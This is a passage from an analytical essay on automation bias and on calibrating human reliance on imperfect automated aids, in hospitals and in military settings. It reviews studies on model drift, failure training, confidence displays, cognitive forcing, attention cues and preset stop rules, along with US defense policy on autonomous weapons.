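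A risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration drifted without any such outcry. The score estimates each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died in that time fell from 18.3 percent for 2016 scores to 14.3 percent for 2020 scores. They estimate this meant 18,288 more false positives.

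Almost all of this fall came from a lower base rate. In 2016, about 38 of every 1,000 veterans went on to be hospitalised or die, and 18 of them were among the 100 with the highest scores. In 2020 the figures were 30 and 14. The 100 highest-scoring veterans therefore included just under half of the cases in both years, but there were fewer cases in 2020. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told HMP Global Learning Network that less acutely ill patients had stayed at home during the pandemic. Refitting the model without the inputs that had changed most did not help, as one would expect if the inputs weren't the main problem.

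Kolla and colleagues worked this out from old records in 2023 and 2024. Several offices had used the high-scoring group to track whether high-risk veterans were receiving palliative care. That measure became less reliable as a larger share of the group turned out not to be at high risk. Parikh suggested monitoring inputs as well as outcomes, because a sudden drop in laboratory tests is visible immediately, while outcomes take 90 days to observe.

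Many hospitals do little monitoring of either kind. A senior official at a large medical centre, interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the centre had begun by aiming for one check a year.

### What carries over to combat

Sepsis in a ward and bombs on a mined road are both rare, so false alerts can outnumber true ones in either setting. A false alert only wastes a nurse's time, but it can expose a soldier to fire. Hospitals can also pause a tool that gives too many false alerts more easily, because nurses can go back to assessing patients as they did before.

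Lack of practice could erode skill more in war than the colonoscopy studies suggest, because a bomb-disposal team may send the robot every time, while the Polish doctors still worked without AI on many days. But soldiers whose own lives depend on the search may stay more attentive than a doctor examining one more patient. The hospital studies can't show which effect is stronger.

An enemy makes drift faster and more harmful. Insurgents in Iraq obstructed the robots on purpose, whereas the pandemic only happened to change the sepsis model's patients. A yearly check would be of little use against an opponent who adapts within weeks, or a jammer that someone can switch on in a second.

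Hospital staff also usually have time to question a tool. When the revised sepsis model flagged a case before the doctors did, its lead was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. How doctors handle alerts is therefore weak evidence of how people respond when they have to act on one immediately.

The biggest difference is that a hospital can more easily find out afterwards what its tool missed. Michigan could count the 1,709 sepsis cases that the Epic model had missed because those patients were still in its records, but a patrol has no way to count the missed bombs that never went off. Even with complete records, the Michigan evaluation was published about three years after the Epic model's release. An army could easily use an equally weak detector for longer without learning how much it misses.

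## Trials of ways to keep reliance in line with capability

A patrol that can't count the bombs its detector misses can't directly learn how much to rely on it. Researchers have tried to help such operators by changing their training, the machine's display or the rules for using it. How much operators say they trust a machine is a poor predictor of how they use it, so the useful trials are those that record what operators do.

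A trial also has to measure both how often operators follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. An operator follows 12 of its 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of its 80 right ones, making 20 mistakes. After some remedy, the operator follows only 6 wrong answers but rejects 16 right ones. The remedy has halved the errors from over-reliance but raised total mistakes to 22. It could still be worth having if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, for example when the aid recommends air strikes.

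### Before use

The most direct way to prepare operators is to let them see the system fail before a failure can hurt anyone. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 volunteers use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Some had practised with an aid that occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis, while others had only been told that it might. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's later advice. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

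The extra checking takes time, and seeing failures can put people off a good tool, as it did with Dzindolet's students. Training should probably show failures about as often as they occur in the field, and in the conditions that cause them. For example, a bomb-disposal crew that has only practised with flat batteries hasn't learned how rubble affects its robot. A short experiment with 24 people can't show whether operators keep checking after months of deployment. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason.

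Telling people about a system's limits takes less effort than letting them practise with it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 418 adults in the UK, who each rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. Beforehand, some saw examples of confident or unconfident assessments, and others saw none. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer.

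That group rated individual assessments differently from the people who had seen no examples, but its overall trust in the system did not differ after the researchers controlled for factors such as people's general readiness to trust AI. What people learned beforehand explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how well their trust ratings for each case matched the AI's performance, while the particular set of 15 cases they saw explained about 31 percent.

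Ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, unsurprisingly, since participants never found out which assessments were correct. They also made no decisions based on the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about limits changes reliance.

### During use

A confidence display shows how likely the system is to be right in the present case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change as they flew. Those with the display had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This evidence is unusually good because the participants were trained pilots and the experiment measured how well they flew.

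The display can help only if the confidence figure is accurate, and a system in unfamiliar conditions can be confident and wrong. In one of Ventura and colleagues' cases, the AI gave a melanoma score of 98 but a reliability score of 11, which meant the picture was a poor match for those in its training data. Someone who saw only the first number would have had little reason to doubt it. But everyone in the experiment saw both, so the results don't show how much the second number helps.

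Explanations are a weaker remedy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. It also cites work in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An explanation such as "disturbed soil beside the culvert" is useful to a soldier who can check it through a camera, but without that view it may only sound convincing.

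Extra information about automation can also make operators perform worse. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once, while software estimated their workload and offered or imposed automation. The display showed what the automation was doing and why in some sessions but not in others. With the fuller display, the aviators were worse at multitasking, monitoring the system, understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next.

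Vogl and colleagues describe the first result as higher workload, although the aviators' workload ratings and their heart and pupil measurements did not clearly differ. They recommend plain displays by default, with details available on demand. That is sensible for automation that seldom fails, but with a weak system the hidden details may include the only sign that something is wrong.

*Cognitive forcing* makes it harder to accept an answer automatically, for instance by asking for the operator's own answer before showing the machine's. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. The best-known experiment is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Operators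 may well look for a way around a safeguard that annoys them.

*AI Watchdog*, however, describes a later test with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's probably helps most when they can go back to the evidence they used, which they couldn't do in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task. It could also make people stick to their answer when the machine is right, an effect that wouldn't show up in a trial that counted only how often people accepted wrong advice. Answering first also takes time, which a missile crew with a minute to decide may not have.

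Another option is to hold people accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who were accountable for either one made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for a separate tracking task didn't help. Similarly, an officer who has to account only for the number of targets processed has little reason to check them.

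*Reflection prompts* ask operators to question a machine's answer after they have seen it. A prompt for a doctor might point out that the patient is unusual, or ask what else could explain the symptoms. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues staged in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. 75 percent of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist. A prompt asking which engine's instruments showed a fire might have stopped some of the pilots who followed the automated checklist.

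Jovchevski and colleagues argue for reflection prompts on philosophical grounds but do not test them. They accept that prompts are unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide, and that users may learn to click through them. To counter the clicking through, they propose follow-up questions that are unpredictable and respond to what the user has said. This would probably keep people thinking for longer, but it would also slow them down more. A convincing trial would need to measure how often people follow wrong advice after their hundredth prompt, when the novelty has worn off.

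Some displays are designed to direct the operator's eyes to important changes. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested one with 25 students, most of whom had some military training. The students protected a convoy by supervising three simulated drone operators. If an eye tracker showed that a student hadn't looked at an important change within three seconds, the display drew attention to it with a message, a change of colour or a flashing box. Each student did one session with these cues and one without.

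The students scored higher on average with the cues, but only those whose first session had no cues showed a clear gain. The simplest explanation is that the cues and practice each raised scores by a similar amount. These gains would add up if the cues came in the second session and cancel out if they came in the first. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task. The cues didn't make the students significantly faster at deciding what to do after an interruption, and 88 percent said they hadn't noticed the cues.

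Jei and colleagues could not calibrate the eye tracker properly for two of the 25 students. In such a session, an operator who had learned to wait for the cues could be worse off than one who had never had them.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system for directing attention in real aircraft during air-combat manoeuvres. Participants did other combat tasks while an autonomous agent appeared to be flying the aircraft. With the system on, they performed better, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. These gains are useful, but higher trust indicates better calibration only if participants also catch more of the autonomy's mistakes or spend less time watching it when it is working well.

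### After the system changes

All the remedies so far can go out of date when a system degrades. A system that monitors itself could warn the operator that it has degraded. Jovchevski and colleagues call such warnings *defeaters*, meaning signals that an answer may be unreliable and that the operator should look at other evidence.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a warning of this kind on 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Some saw a continuous display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to drive itself. They took control faster than the other drivers when they needed to, but also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is reasonable as long as the display works, but if the warning comes late or not at all, as in the Tesla crashes, drivers who have learned to wait for it are in more danger than those who haven't.

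An independent cross-check can catch faults that a system can't detect in itself, but it has to be independent in practice, which the autopilot's check on the Royal Majesty was not. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the failures that don't also affect the monitor. If half of all failures come from jamming that blinds the monitor too, it will miss all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 55 percent in total. Adding a second person may not help either, as Skitka's pairs of students showed.

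When someone knows about a fault, the next operator needs to know too, and the new watch on the Gettysburg did not. To address a similar problem in hospitals, Starmer and colleagues (2014) trained junior doctors at nine hospitals to hand over patients using a fixed structure. They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the training. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and handovers took no longer.

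The doctors were handing over information about patients, not faulty machines. There were also no comparison hospitals, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Still, a required line about which equipment isn't working would take a ship's crew a few seconds per watch. It would help only if crews had recorded the faults, which the earlier Turkish Airlines crews had not done.

Drills without the tool should keep people able to work without it, but they need to cover the right skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

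This suggests that a bomb-disposal team should practise deciding where to search as well as handling the tools, but it wasn't a trial of drills, so it doesn't show how often pilots should practise. Drills take time from other training and can be dangerous. A team that practises approaching live bombs on foot would lose the robot's protection.

Finally, a unit can decide in advance when it will stop using a tool. In the bomb-search example, the detector's break-even hit rate was 44 percent when the operator searched lightly where it gave no alert. A unit could hide dummy bombs on a practice road and stop using the detector if it finds half of them or fewer. (Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays to test screeners.) The table shows how often this rule would lead the unit to stop using a working detector that finds 70 percent of bombs, and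 a degraded one that finds 30 percent.

| Stop if the detector finds | Chance of stopping a working detector | Chance of stopping a degraded detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer of 5 dummies | 16% | 84% |
| 5 or fewer of 10 | 15% | 95% |
| 10 or fewer of 20 | 5% | 98% |

With 20 dummies, the rule makes few mistakes. But the dummies have to resemble the bombs the enemy is using now, or the unit will measure how well the detector finds the wrong bombs. The limit should also depend on what the team would do without the detector, since a team short of time should keep even a degraded one.

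The case for such limits rests more on this kind of arithmetic than on experiments, and people may ignore them. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't stable by a set height, but the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews did so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings ended safely, so crews learn that they can ignore the limit. A commander who has just lost the use of a detector while a convoy is waiting would be under similar pressure to make an exception.

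### Official rules

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also calls for training in what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended, it must stop or get input from an operator before continuing.

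These requirements fit some of the evidence. Realistic training could include practice with failures, and the requirement to stop or ask resembles a preset limit. But "appropriate levels of human judgment" describes a goal, and the person with authority to refuse may still accept whatever the machine recommends. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. A stricter rule would require the military to show, before fielding a system, that trained operators catch a certain share of its errors in tests.

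The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. Less testing would make calibration especially difficult, because operators can't match their trust to a system's performance if nobody has measured it.

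Proposals also differ on what the rules should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updating the existing definitions. CSIS goes further and argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The scope matters because much over-reliance happens before anyone fires a weapon. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was not a weapon, but its answer nearly led to an armed boarding. Congress may add requirements too. A Senate panel has approved its own provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

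Kahn notes that two international texts mention automation bias directly. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that the United States launched in 2023. It says that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The other is the draft that governments have been negotiating in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

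Naming the problem gives governments a reason to act on it, but the evidence doesn't show that a training course is enough. A government could say it had trained its operators after giving them either the kind of warning that Ventura and colleagues gave or the kind of practice that Bahner and colleagues gave. An hour of slides about automation bias is closer to the warning.

### Training or automatic limits

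*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) recommends teaching operators about the system's limits and their own tendency to take more risks when they feel safe. It also recommends that militaries introduce AI gradually, starting in training, and monitor the operators as well as the machine. Military aviators already work this way, with regular instruction and continual checks on their performance.

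Kahn adds that armed forces have more control over their users than companies do, because they can set the training, testing and doctrine. A car company can't make its customers practise for a month. But the US Army used that control to drill Patriot crews in routines that taught them little about doubtful tracks. Using it well depends partly on research into trust between people and machines, and *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied this directly.

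Critics of relying on training can argue that it asks people to watch for rare failures and then act at once, which they do badly. On this view, a system should automatically lose some of its authority outside the conditions in which engineers have tested it. For example, engineers could block a targeting program from recommending any building whose record is more than a year old. The rule would not depend on a busy officer's judgment, and it would probably have stopped the program from recommending the school in Minab.

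A fixed rule that gives a machine control can work well. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely. The flight manual tells them to stay out of the loop but watch closely. Training and the rule support each other here, but the computer is very reliable and the launch lasts only seconds. A weak system needs a rule for returning control from the machine to the operator.

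Vogl and colleagues compared two ways of handing tasks to automation. In some sessions, aviators chose when to hand over a task, and in others the software took it over when it estimated that they were too busy. The aviators understood the situation better when they made the choice themselves. They used the automation for a similar share of the time in both kinds of session, but looked less at one of the automated tasks when they had chosen to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but it could also be complacency, since a person who stops looking at an automated task may miss the automation's failures.

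The experiment shows that a forced change of control can confuse people, which is a serious objection to abrupt automatic limits. But the operator's workload, not the machine's reliability, triggered the changes, and they gave control to the automation instead of taking it away. A test of the critics' proposal would degrade the machine without telling the operators, and compare operators who had trained for failures with operators whose machine gave up control automatically.

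An automatic limit also depends on the machine detecting that conditions have changed. The age of a database entry is easy to check, but a camera may not detect the fog blocking its view, and an enemy will look for changes that the software can't detect. Training is more useful in these cases, because a person may notice that something is odd without knowing what is causing it.

The choice also depends on what happens when the machine stops. If a targeting program rejects an old record, the strike is delayed while someone checks a recent picture. If a ship's air defences shut down because the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft has failed, a missile may get through. It would be safer for the defences to turn off only automatic firing, warn the crew and let them fire by hand. How well the crew did this would depend on how well they had practised.
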